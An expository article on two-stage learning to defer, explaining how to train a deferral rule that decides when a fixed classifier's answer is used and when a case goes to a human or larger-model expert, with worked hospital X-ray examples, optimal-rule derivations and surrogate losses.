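# Two-stage learning to defer: training a deferral rule for a predictor that cannot be changed

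## What it means to add a deferral rule to a fixed predictor

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning about systems that, for each case, either use a model's answer or pass the case to an expert. The expert may be a person or a larger, more expensive model. In two-stage learning to defer, the model already exists and stays fixed, so the only thing left to learn is the rule for choosing which cases to pass on.

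A hospital buys an image classifier that labels every chest X-ray. Some of the labels are wrong, and the radiologists do not have time to read every scan, so the hospital must decide which ones they read. The radiologists are the *expert*, and the classifier is the *predictor*, the model whose answer is used when a case does not go to the expert. The *deferral rule*, which many papers call the rejector, is a function that maps each scan to 0 (use the predictor's label) or 1 (send the scan to a radiologist). The *deferral rate* is the share of scans sent to the radiologists. Each of those scans has a *deferral cost*, which may be a fixed fee for the radiologist's time, the radiologist's possible error, or both.

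The rule has to work before any radiologist has looked at the scan, because the hospital is trying to limit how many scans radiologists read. It can only estimate, from the scan and the predictor's output, whether the predictor or the radiologist is more likely to be right. The same structure appears where no person is involved. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) point to the demand for systems in which a small model handles easy inputs and only the difficult ones go to a large model.

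### The system loss

A deferral rule is good if the whole system makes few errors at an acceptable price. To score it, go through the cases one by one. Where the predictor answers, count 1 if the predictor is wrong. Where the expert answers, count 1 if the expert is wrong, and add the fee. The average of these counts is the system loss:

$$L(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(X))\cdot\mathbf{1}\{h(X)\neq Y\}+r(X)\cdot\big(\mathbf{1}\{M\neq Y\}+c\big)\big]$$

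Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ the true label, $h$ the predictor, $M$ the expert's answer and $r$ the deferral rule. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. The fee $c$ is measured in errors, so $c=0.05$ means that twenty consultations count as much as one wrong diagnosis. Joint training searches over both $h$ and $r$, while two-stage learning holds $h$ fixed and searches only over $r$.

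Authors write this loss slightly differently. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, allow any cost for the predictor's and the expert's mistakes, and a fee that varies by case. Soen and colleagues take the fee out of the average and add it separately as $c$ times the deferral rate, which gives the same value.

Some invented figures show how the terms interact. Suppose the hospital tests three policies on 1,000 scans, with a fee of 0.05.

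| Policy | Scans read by radiologists | Wrong final labels | Accuracy | System loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor answers everything | 0 | 100 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Radiologists read everything | 1,000 | 60 | 94% | 0.11 |
| Deferral rule sends on 200 scans | 200 | 50 | 95% | 0.06 |

The combined system does better than either the predictor or the radiologists alone because the 200 scans sent to the radiologists include 60 of the predictor's 100 errors, and the radiologists misread only 10 of the 200. If the rule had picked 200 scans at random, they would have included about 20 of the predictor's errors, and the combined system would have been little better than the predictor.

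Changing the fee changes the rule and the deferral rate. Plotting the system's accuracy against the deferral rate gives the *deferral curve*. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, produce such curves by trying a range of fixed fees and recording the share of cases deferred and the combined accuracy of predictor and expert for each. The hospital's curve would start at 90% with no deferral, pass through 95% at a deferral rate of 20%, and end at 94% when the radiologists read everything. The older accuracy-reject curve, which appears in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), measures the predictor's performance only on the cases it does not reject.

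The curve is useful to a hospital that knows how many scans its staff can read in a day but cannot say how to weigh a consultation against a misdiagnosis. The hospital can choose a deferral rate its staff can handle and read the accuracy off the curve. Similarly, *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, says that for models that may abstain, setting a minimum coverage (the share of cases the model answers) is easier than fixing a penalty for each abstention in advance.

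### From rejecting a case to deferring it

The idea began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision problem, assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Highleyman (1962), who credits Chow with the general solution, describes the simple case that became standard in later work: a correct reading has zero cost, an error has one fixed cost, and a rejection has a smaller fixed cost.

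To derive the rule, let an error have a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of $d$, and let $p$ be the probability that the machine's best answer is right. The expected loss is $1-p$ for answering and $d$ for rejecting, so the machine should reject whenever $p$ is below $1-d$. With $d=0.1$, it answers only if its best answer is at least 90% likely to be right. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces all confidence-based methods to Chow's two papers. The most common of these methods today is *confidence thresholding*, which defers whenever the predictor's own confidence falls below a set level.

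Chow's set-up assigns the same loss $d$ to every rejected case, whoever handles it afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that constant with the decision-maker's actual loss on each case and named the problem learning to defer. They also proved that rejection with a constant loss is a special case of their problem. If the expert has the same expected loss on every case, that loss and the fixed penalty for deferring add up to a constant, and the two training objectives coincide.

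Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on non-pigmented tumours. Under Chow's rule, it should pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at non-pigmented tumours, the system does better by keeping the model's answer. Such a doctor is a *specialist expert*, accurate on some kinds of case and poor on others, and a threshold on the model's confidence alone cannot account for this variation.

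Madras and colleagues mostly trained the predictor and the deferral rule together and treated the expert as fixed. But they described one method that works on an existing classifier. It sets two cut-offs on the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The system answers "no" below the lower cut-off and "yes" above the upper one, and defers everything in between. Choosing the cut-offs to minimize the whole system's loss brings the expert's errors into training, but the rule still depends only on the score. They also proposed a more flexible rule that uses the input as well, since the expert's errors may vary across inputs differently from the model's.

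The field still lacked a loss function with a guarantee. The system loss changes in jumps, because a small change to the rule's parameters usually changes no decision but occasionally flips one. Gradient-based training needs a slope to follow, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute, the *surrogate loss*. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it also minimises the true loss under stated conditions, such as unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Mozannar and Sontag pointed out that the loss used by Madras and colleagues is not consistent, and earlier attempts at a consistent loss for rejection had succeeded only for problems with two classes.

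Mozannar and Sontag's solution was to treat deferral as one more class. A classifier for $K$ diseases normally produces $K$ scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities that sum to 1. Theirs produces $K+1$, the last being a score for "defer". If $p_y$ is the probability on the true label and $p_\perp$ the probability on "defer", the loss for one training case is

$$-\log p_y-\mathbf{1}\{M=Y\}\cdot\log p_\perp$$

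When the expert got the training case wrong, the second term is zero, leaving the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier. When the expert was right, the loss also falls as the probability on "defer" rises. After training, the system picks the highest of the $K+1$ scores and sends the case to the expert if that is the defer score. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that at its minimum the system defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the best available label. The method needs only one extra output on a standard network. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes it as prediction over an enlarged set of actions and calls it the dominant approach to joint training. The method has a known weakness when deferral carries a fee.

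The hospital cannot use this loss as it stands. The disease scores and the defer score share one softmax, so a training step that raises the probability of deferring lowers the probability of every disease. Changing the predictor along with the rule is intended in joint training, because training can then focus the predictor on the cases that the expert gets wrong. But the hospital bought its classifier and cannot change its disease scores, so it can train only the decision to defer.

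### Why the predictor stays fixed, and how much of it is readable

Papers on the subject most often cite cost as the reason for keeping the predictor fixed. Soen and colleagues note that retraining a modern pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive, and *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) links the growth of two-stage methods to the arrival of large pretrained models. Ownership is another reason, since a vendor that sells predictions through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs, keeps the weights to itself. In medicine, certification also matters because a regulator clears a particular version of a device, and a hospital that altered the weights might need a new review before using it.

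How much information the builder of the deferral rule has depends on which of these reasons applies. Punzi and colleagues observe that a rejector may have access to only the inputs, to the inputs and the predictor's outputs, or even to the predictor's architecture and parameters. For a fixed predictor, three levels of access matter in practice.

*Internal features are readable* when the hospital runs the classifier on its own machines and can inspect the network. The last hidden layer turns each scan into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a small deferral model can take that list as input. The deferral model then doesn't have to learn about X-rays from scratch, which helps when there are few training cases.

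*Class probabilities are readable* when the classifier returns a probability for each class, such as 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.12 for no finding. This is enough for confidence thresholding, which usually looks only at the largest probability. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that such a rule does not model the errors of whatever handles the deferred cases. A trained deferral rule can use all the probabilities and the scan itself.

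*Only the final answer is readable* when the service returns just the word "pneumonia", so the deferral rule has no confidence score to compare with a threshold. The rule must either work from the scan and the returned label, or the hospital can pay for several answers to the same case and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Punzi and colleagues describe this second approach for predictors in general. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same scan, the hospital would need to submit slightly altered copies of the scan.

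*Black-box access* means being able to read the predictor's outputs but not read or change its weights. The outputs may include probabilities or only labels. Limited access restricts the inputs available to the deferral rule, but it does not prevent training, because the system loss depends on the predictor only through its final answer, $h(X)$, which even a service that returns only labels provides.

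### The data that the second stage needs

Training the rule requires past cases, each with the input, the true label, the predictor's output and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag's joint method uses all of these except the predictor's output, which the hospital can obtain by running the classifier once on each scan.

The hospital should preferably train the deferral rule on cases that the vendor did not use to train the predictor. A large network can fit its training cases almost perfectly, so the record for those cases would contain hardly any predictor errors, and a rule trained on them would rarely defer. The hospital's own recent scans avoid this problem and also resemble the scans that the system will process later.

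When the expert is a person, the true labels have to come from a source other than the reading being tested, such as a biopsy, a later diagnosis or a panel of several readers. If the hospital used each radiologist's own reading as the true label, the radiologist would be right every time by construction, and with no fee for deferring, the best rule would appear to be to defer every scan.

Expert answers are usually harder to get than labelled cases. If the expert is a larger model, the developer can run it on as many cases as the budget allows, but radiologists have to read scans one at a time. Punzi and colleagues cite this scarcity as a reason to train in stages, since the predictor can learn from every labelled case and only the deferral rule depends on the smaller set with human answers. Madras and colleagues suggest that the answers need not come from the person who will receive the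 deferred cases, because people's decisions show common trends. That is reasonable for mistakes that most radiologists share, but less so for a specialist, whose particular strengths would disappear in an average over colleagues.

The expert may also have information that is not available to the rule, such as the patient's history. Mozannar and Sontag explicitly allow for this. Although the history is not an input to the rule, the expert's recorded answers are correct more often on the kinds of scan where the history helps.

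### One procedure under several names

The literature has no settled name for this setting. Soen and colleagues treat "post-hoc" and "two-stage" as the same setting, in which the base model is fixed and only the deferral rule is learned. Punzi and colleagues use "staged", as opposed to "joint", and the survey of the reject option uses "sequential" learning. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) uses "two-stage" in the same sense but lists the predictor among the experts, so "deferring" there can mean using the predictor's own answer.

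The terms "two-stage", "black box" and "post-hoc" have other meanings in some papers. Madras and colleagues call their framework two-stage because the model decides first and the person second, and the black box in their paper is the expert. The "post-hoc" methods of Narasimhan and colleagues are closer to two-stage learning, but in one of them the expert's answers influence the predictor before it is frozen, which affects how the results apply. The developer first trains the base model with a joint loss such as Mozannar and Sontag's, with the fee set to zero, then freezes the class scores and trains a new defer score for whatever fee applies. A hospital could train a defer score for a bought classifier in this way, but it could not adapt the vendor's class scores to its own radiologists.

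## The best deferral rule a fixed predictor allows

The *Bayes-optimal deferral rule* is the rule with the lowest expected loss for a given predictor, expert and set of inputs. If a hospital knew how often its classifier and its radiologists were right on each kind of scan, it could apply this rule directly, sending a scan to a radiologist whenever the radiologist's advantage in accuracy was worth the fee. No hospital knows these probabilities, so training tries to approximate the rule.

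### Comparing the predictor with the expert

For an input $x$, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the predictor's answer is right and $q(x)$ the probability that the expert's answer is right. If the predictor answers, the expected loss is $1-p(x)$. If the expert answers, it is $1-q(x)+c$. Putting these into the system loss and collecting the terms that contain $r$ gives

$$L(r)=\Pr(h(X)\neq Y)+\mathbb{E}\big[r(X)\cdot(p(X)-q(X)+c)\big]$$

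The first term is the predictor's own error rate, which the deferral rule cannot change. The second term adds $p(x)-q(x)+c$ for every case that the rule defers. The loss is therefore lowest when the rule defers the cases for which this amount is negative, and no others:

$$r^*(x)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad q(x)-p(x)>c$$

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove this for a pair of trained classifiers, extending a result by Mozannar and Sontag that did not include a fee. The proof makes no assumption about how the developer trained the predictor. If the expert is always right, $q(x)=1$ and the rule reduces to Chow's, with the fee as the loss for a rejection. Soen and colleagues state the rule for any loss function, replacing the difference in accuracy with the difference in expected loss. A hospital would need that version if it considered a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm.

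The difference $q(x)-p(x)$ is the expert's *gain* on a case. In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write it as the chance of a rescue, where the expert is right and the predictor wrong, minus the chance of harm, where the expert is wrong and the predictor right. Cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. A rule based only on the predictor's mistakes will also defer cases that both get wrong, so the hospital pays a radiologist and still gets a wrong diagnosis.

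When several radiologists share the work, $q(x)$ is the chance that whoever reads the scan is right, which can be far lower than the accuracy of their consensus. Suppose each member of a large group, judging independently, has a 70% chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question about a scan. The majority will almost always be right, but if only one member reads the scan, the answer will be wrong 30% of the time. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove a related result in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*: for squared error, replacing experts' varying answers with their average gives a biased estimate of the system's loss.

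A wrong deferral decision costs the distance between the gain and the fee. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the total excess loss of an arbitrary rule $r$, which simplifies to

$$L(r)-L(r^*)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|q(X)-p(X)-c|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r(X)\neq r^*(X)\}\big]$$

A rule built from imperfect estimates may disagree with the best rule on many scans and still lose very little, provided that the gain from deferring those scans is near the fee.

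### A worked example

Suppose that scans fall into four equally common groups, that the deferral rule can tell the groups apart, and that the fee is 0.05. The figures are invented.

| Group | Predictor's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Gain | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | Keep |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Defer |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 | Keep |
| D | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 | Keep |

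The best rule defers only group B. The expert is more accurate than the predictor on group D by 0.02, but this gain is smaller than the 0.05 fee for deferring. The system's accuracy is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.80, which is 80%, compared with 72.5% for the predictor alone and 78% for the expert alone.

Confidence thresholding ignores the expert's accuracy. Even if the predictor's confidence equals its true accuracy in every group, a threshold that defers 25% of scans picks group C, where the predictor is weakest and the expert is weaker still. Accuracy falls to 71.25%, so the hospital pays for expert readings of a quarter of its scans and gets lower accuracy than if it had deferred none. In the excess-loss formula, each group B scan that the rule keeps adds 0.25, and each group C scan that it defers adds 0.10. Each group is a quarter of the total, so the excess is 0.0875, and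 the system loss is 0.30, compared with 0.2125 for the best rule.

The two deferral curves are as follows.

| Deferral rate | Best rule | Confidence thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 25% | 80% (defers B) | 71.25% (defers C) |
| 50% | 80.5% (B and D) | 78.75% (C and B) |
| 75% | 79.25% (B, D and either A or C) | 79.25% (C, B and D) |
| 100% | 78% | 78% |

Confidence thresholding never reaches 80%. Its best result, 79.25%, takes three times as many consultations as the best rule needs to do better.

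### How a cap on deferral becomes a cost

If a hospital has a limit on consultations instead of a value for $c$, it aims to minimize errors while deferring at most a fraction $b$ of cases.

The solution is to rank cases by gain and defer from the top down until the budget runs out or the gain reaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove this for a batch of requests by an exchange argument. If a rule defers one case and keeps another with a larger gain, swapping the two raises expected accuracy without using more of the budget. Repeating such swaps leads to the ranking. The gain of the last case inside the budget then works just like a fee, because the rule defers the cases above it and keeps the cases below it. Jitkrittum and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a Lagrange multiplier, a price attached to the constraint. Okati and colleagues give an explicit formula for the cutoff $t$ that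 holds for any fixed predictor:

$$t=\arg\min_{\tau\ge 0}\Big\{\tau b+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(q(X)-p(X)-\tau,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

A small increase in $\tau$ raises the first term at the rate $b$ and lowers the second at a rate equal to the share of cases whose gain exceeds $\tau$. The two changes cancel when that share equals $b$. In the four-group example with a cap of 25%, any cutoff from 0.02 up to just under 0.30 selects group B alone, so the cap leads to the same rule as the fee of 0.05. With a cap of 60%, the cutoff is zero and the rule defers groups B and D. It leaves the rest of the cap unused because sending more scans to the radiologists would lower accuracy.

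A cutoff on the gain may not use the whole budget when scans tie. Suppose the radiologists can read only 10% of scans. Group B makes up 25% of scans, all with the same gain, so a cutoff defers either all of them or none. The hospital does best by deferring each group B scan with probability 0.4, which uses the whole budget and gives an accuracy of 75.5%. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove that a threshold with random tie-breaking is optimal under a single constraint. They also prove that without randomness, finding the best classifier and deferral rule under a cap is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently. The problem is hard because choosing which whole groups to defer under the cap is a knapsack problem, and it stays hard when the classifier is fixed.

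Other papers handle ties differently. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) assumes that class probabilities vary continuously across inputs. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves that for any budget in the relevant range, there is a price at which an optimal strategy spends exactly that budget. Real scans rarely have identical scores, so a developer can adjust the cutoff until the desired share of validation cases lies above it. Soen and colleagues describe this method as common practice, and it does not require retraining the score.

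### When a confidence threshold is enough

Confidence thresholding first defers the cases with the lowest $p(x)$, while the best rule first defers those with the lowest $p(x)-q(x)$. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the two rules have the same deferral curve if these quantities rank all cases in the same order.

They call this condition necessary and sufficient, but their proof covers only sufficiency. Apart from ties, necessity follows from the exchange argument. If confidence and the expert's gain are both lower on one kind of case than on another, some threshold defers the low-gain cases and keeps the high-gain ones, and swapping them would raise accuracy. Thresholding is therefore optimal at every deferral rate exactly when lower confidence never comes with lower gain. Groups B and C violate this condition because the predictor is less accurate on C and the expert's gain is also lower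 there.

An expert who is equally accurate on every case satisfies the condition. If the radiologists in the example were right 78% of the time in each group, the gains would be −0.17 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.23 for C and −0.02 for D, and deferring the least confident groups first would be correct. The best rule would defer B and C and reach 82.75% accuracy, even though the radiologists' average accuracy would be no higher than before.

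Confidence thresholding can still work when the expert's accuracy varies, as long as it falls more slowly than the predictor's as cases get harder. This can happen when the expert is a large model that struggles with the same inputs as a small predictor, but less. This helps explain why Jitkrittum and colleagues find thresholding highly competitive in ordinary classification tasks. They also identify three situations in which it fails, which they and later authors have tested on image benchmarks.

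A specialist expert is the most direct example of how a threshold on the classifier's confidence can defer the wrong cases, as in Madras and colleagues' melanoma scenario. The threshold can defer cases that the specialist handles badly. It can also hold back cases in the specialist's area because the classifier is fairly confident about them.

Label noise also wastes consultations. Suppose that the recorded labels for some types of scan are effectively random draws from $L$ classes. The predictor and the expert then each match the label with probability $1/L$, however good they are. Because the predictor's chance of being right is very low, a threshold defers these scans early, but the gain is zero and the hospital's fee is wasted.

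A classifier's confidence scores can be badly wrong under distribution shift, because it estimates probabilities for the population it was trained on. If it saw few examples of a disease in training and is then used in a clinic where the disease is common, it may assign high confidence to a wrong diagnosis. A confidence threshold would leave that case to the classifier even if a radiologist would recognise the disease. Ranking cases by true accuracy might still be right under distribution shift, but the confidence score no longer provides that ranking. This differs from the problem with a specialist expert or noisy labels, where ranking by true accuracy can fail even when the hospital knows $p(x)$ exactly.

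A learned rule can avoid these failures by estimating the expert's accuracy as well as the predictor's. Jitkrittum and colleagues also describe two conditions under which learning is unlikely to help.

One possibility is that the expert's probabilities are the true class probabilities. The expert can still be wrong, because the same scan may be compatible with more than one diagnosis. To estimate the expert's confidence, the rule would have to estimate the highest true class probability, which the predictor was trained to do. If the predictor does this well, a small deferral model is unlikely to do better without additional information, such as a fresh dataset.

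The other condition is that none of the rule's inputs predict the expert's errors. The best available estimate of $q(x)$ is then the expert's average accuracy, which is the same for every case. Subtracting $p(x)$ from a constant ranks cases by the predictor's confidence alone, so the learned rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold.

### Limits set by the fixed predictor

The best rule in the four-group example still gets 20% of scans wrong. Group C accounts for 11.25 of those 20 percentage points. The system leaves this group to the predictor because the expert is even worse there. Deferral can only choose between the predictor's answer and the expert's, so when both are poor, improving the system requires a better predictor or a different expert.

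A developer who could retrain the predictor could give up accuracy on group B to gain accuracy on group C, which a deferral rule alone cannot do. Group B goes to the expert anyway, so the predictor's accuracy on it does not affect the system's accuracy. Suppose that retraining lowered the predictor's accuracy on group B from 0.60 to 0.40 and raised it on group C from 0.55 to 0.70. The predictor's overall accuracy would fall from 72.5% to 71.25%, but the system's would rise from 80% to 83.75%.

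Okati and colleagues give a condition under which changing the predictor's parameters can lower its loss on the cases it keeps. If the predictor already has the lowest average loss over all cases that its model family allows, the average slope of the loss with respect to its parameters is zero. If the slope over the deferred cases is not zero, the slope over the kept cases must also be nonzero, because the two cancel. Some small change to the parameters then lowers the loss on the kept cases. The result does not establish how large the improvement is.

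### The hindsight oracle

Papers often compare deferral rules with an oracle that sees the correct answer and picks whichever party has it. Jitkrittum and colleagues plot such oracles to show how much a rule could improve. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares a small language model with the larger Gemma 4 31B-it on the same 1,218 test prompts. The small model was 92.69% accurate and the larger one 87.52%. The larger model was right where the small one was wrong on only 37 prompts, so even perfect deferral would add only about 3 percentage points to the small model's accuracy. Given the two accuracies, the larger model must have been wrong where the small one was right on about 100 prompts.

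A deferral rule can still be good if it falls far short of the oracle. In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, Chen (2026) studies language models whose answers vary from run to run, and distinguishes the oracle from the commitment ceiling, the best result a rule can achieve when it must choose one model before seeing that model's answer. The ceiling depends only on each model's chance of success, while the oracle's accuracy also depends on how often the models fail together.

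The same arithmetic applies to the four groups. With no fee, the best rule based on group membership scores 80.5%. The oracle also scores 80.5% if, within each group, the weaker party is right only on scans that the better party also gets right. It scores 92.35% if the two parties' errors are independent within each group, and 100% if the parties never misread the same scan. The table of accuracies and the best rule are the same in all three cases. The oracle does better in the last two only because it has information about which individual scans each party will misread.

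### Limits set by what the rule can see

How close a rule can come to the oracle depends on its inputs. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, prove a result for choosing among any number of models. For one predictor and one expert, with no fee, the best accuracy of a rule that sees only a signal $Z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{\Pr(h(X)=Y\mid Z),\ \Pr(M=Y\mid Z)\big\}\Big]$$

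The rule compares the two parties' average accuracy over all cases with the same signal, because it cannot distinguish between those cases. The resulting accuracy can never exceed the oracle's. It equals the accuracy of the better party working alone if that party is at least as accurate as the other for every value of the signal.

A deferral rule that receives only the predictor's outputs can miss cases worth deferring. Suppose the classifier returns "pneumonia, 0.70" for equal numbers of adults' and children's scans, and is right on 70% of each group. The radiologist is right on 50% of the adults' scans and 95% of the children's, an average of 72.5%. With a fee of 0.05 for deferring, a rule that receives only the classifier's output keeps every scan, because the average gain of 0.025 is less than the fee. The system is then 70% accurate. A rule that also receives the scan, and can tell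 a child's chest from an adult's, defers only the children's scans and raises the system's accuracy to 82.5%. More training cases would not close the gap, because the classifier's outputs are identical for the two groups.

A predictor's outputs can indicate where an expert is strong if the expert's specialism corresponds to particular predicted labels. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained their deferral models on features of the predictor's probabilities, including which class it ranked first. In their experiments with an expert on dog breeds, a predicted breed was a sign that the expert would do well. The pneumonia example has no such sign, because the label is the same for adults and children.

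Experiments with language models suggest that limits of this kind may be common. Shihab and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that an oracle choosing among them would beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points. The strongest prompt-based router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gap. They caution that a better learning method might find useful information in the prompt that the learned routers missed. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that many of 21 routing methods reach similar accuracy, far below the oracle. More data, larger text encoders and end-to-end fine-tuning added 1.24 percentage points on average across eight of the routers. The paper suggests giving routers evidence from an initial attempt at the task, such as a confidence estimate. A deferral rule that runs after the predictor can already have this evidence for the predictor, one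 of the two parties it chooses between.

Some of the expert's advantage may come from information that never reaches the rule in any form. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) studies groups of cases that no predictor in a chosen class of models can distinguish. A physician who has examined the patient may still be able to tell such cases apart. On an X-ray task, the paper found that human judgement could improve on the algorithms' predictions for a subset of nearly 30% of patients, even though the physicians were not more accurate on average. Such a subset can be identified in advance, so a deferral rule could send all of it to a physician, but the rule cannot pick out the individual patients for whom the examination will change the diagnosis. Alur and colleagues use the physician's judgement itself to separate them, which requires consulting the physician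 first.

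## Loss functions that train the deferral rule

The best rule for a fixed predictor defers a case when the expert's gain in accuracy, $q(x)-p(x)$, is larger than the fee $c$. The hospital's records show only whether the classifier and the radiologist were right on each past scan, not $p(x)$ or $q(x)$, so a training method has to turn those outcomes into a score for new scans. Researchers have proposed four main kinds of loss to do this. Their scores approximate different quantities, which affects the order in which a rule defers cases and whether a hospital can change its deferral rate without retraining.

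Group B from the four-group example is a test case. The predictor is right on 60% of the group's scans and the radiologist on 90%. With a fee of 0.05, the best decision is to defer.

### Regression on who was right

Jitkrittum and colleagues train a score to predict how much better the expert does than the predictor. The training target for a past case is

$$z=\mathbf{1}\{M=Y\}-\mathbf{1}\{h(X)=Y\}$$

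Diff-01 sets the target to 1 when only the expert was right, −1 when only the predictor was right, and 0 otherwise. It fits a small model $g$ to these targets by least squares. The fit approximates the average target among similar cases, which is $q(x)-p(x)$, so $g(x)$ estimates the gain directly. At test time the system defers when $g(x)>c$.

If the two parties' errors in group B are independent, the target is 1 on 36% of scans, −1 on 6% and 0 on the remaining 58%. The average is 0.30, which is the correct gain, and a fit that minimises squared error approximates it. A fit that minimised absolute error would instead approximate the median, which is 0, so the rule would never defer group B.

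Jitkrittum and colleagues also try two targets for experts that are models whose probabilities can be read. One of them, Diff-Prob, is the expert's probability for the true label minus the predictor's. This target varies more smoothly than a record of right and wrong answers, but it does not measure accuracy. Suppose two diagnoses occur 60% and 40% of the time on a certain kind of scan, and a model assigns them those probabilities. The model's top answer is right 60% of the time, but the average probability it gives to the true label is only 0.52. Diff-Prob also uses absolute error, so its score approximates a median.

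MaxProb trains $g$ to predict the expert's highest class probability, again by least squares, and defers when $g(x)$ exceeds the predictor's own highest probability by more than $c$. The target does not involve the true label, so a developer could train this score on unlabelled cases. However, the rule relies on both models' confidence being accurate. If the expert is a radiologist who gives only a diagnosis, Diff-01 is the only one of the three that works.

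The formal guarantee covers Diff-01 alone, and its main step is short. When the trained rule and the best rule disagree about a case, the estimated gain and the true gain lie on opposite sides of the fee. The error in the estimate is then at least as large as the distance from the true gain to the fee, and that distance is what the wrong decision costs. The excess loss of the rule therefore cannot be larger than the average error of the estimated gain. Jitkrittum and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with high probability over the draw of the training cases:

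$$L(\hat r)-L(r^*)\le 2\sqrt{\text{approximation error}+\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error is the mean squared distance between the true gain and the best score in the chosen model family. More data does not reduce it. If the score receives only the predictor's outputs, this error includes everything about the expert's strengths that cannot be inferred from those outputs. The estimation error grows with the richness of the model family and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training cases. Because the bound takes the square root of the whole sum, it falls only as $n^{-1/4}$ even when the approximation error is zero, so halving it takes 16 times as many cases. This is a worst-case rate, but Jitkrittum and colleagues did see Diff-01 overfit badly in one specialist setting, with a network of only two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

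### A weighted choice between keeping and deferring

Narasimhan and colleagues treat deferral as a yes-or-no classification problem in which each past case has two weights. The predictor's error is the weight for deferring, and the expert's error plus the fee is the weight for keeping. For a score $s(x)$, the loss on one case is

$$\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\cdot\varphi(s(x))+\big(\mathbf{1}\{M\neq y\}+c\big)\cdot\varphi(-s(x))$$

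A common choice for $\varphi$ is the logistic loss, $\varphi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is large when $t$ is very negative and close to zero when $t$ is very positive. A predictor error therefore raises the score $s(x)$ in training, and an expert error or a fee lowers it. The system defers when $s(x)>0$.

To find the optimum, let $a$ be the predictor's chance of error on cases like $x$ and $b$ the expected cost of the expert. Write $\sigma$ for the score after the logistic function has squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1. The expected loss is $-a\log\sigma-b\log(1-\sigma)$, and its slope is zero at

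$$\sigma=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

In group B, $a=0.4$ and $b=0.10+0.05=0.15$, so the optimal squeezed score is $0.4/0.55$, or about 0.73. The system defers because this is above 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0 before squeezing. In group D, where the predictor is 80% accurate and the expert 82%, the squeezed score is $0.20/0.43$, or about 0.47, so the system keeps the predictor's answer. In general, the optimal squeezed score is above 0.5 exactly when $a>b$, so deferring when it is above 0.5 is the best rule.

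Narasimhan and colleagues state this optimum for any base classifier. They also bound the whole system's excess loss over the best possible predictor and rule by the sum of two terms. The first increases with how far the trained score is from minimising the weighted loss, and goes to zero as training improves. The second is the predictor's excess error over the best classifier, which the second stage cannot change. The bound assumes that the expert's cost never falls below some positive minimum, which any positive fee guarantees.

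### Several experts at once

A hospital may have a general radiologist and a more expensive chest specialist. Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), treat the predictor and the experts as competing options and train a score for each expert. Option 0 is the predictor, and option $j$ is expert $j$, whose cost $c_j$ is typically an error plus a fee. The loss on one case is

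$$\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}\cdot\ell(0)+\sum_{j}(1-c_j)\cdot\ell(j),\qquad \ell(j)=-\log\frac{e^{s_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}}$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier whose classes are the options, except that several options can count as correct for the same case. At test time the system uses the option with the highest score.

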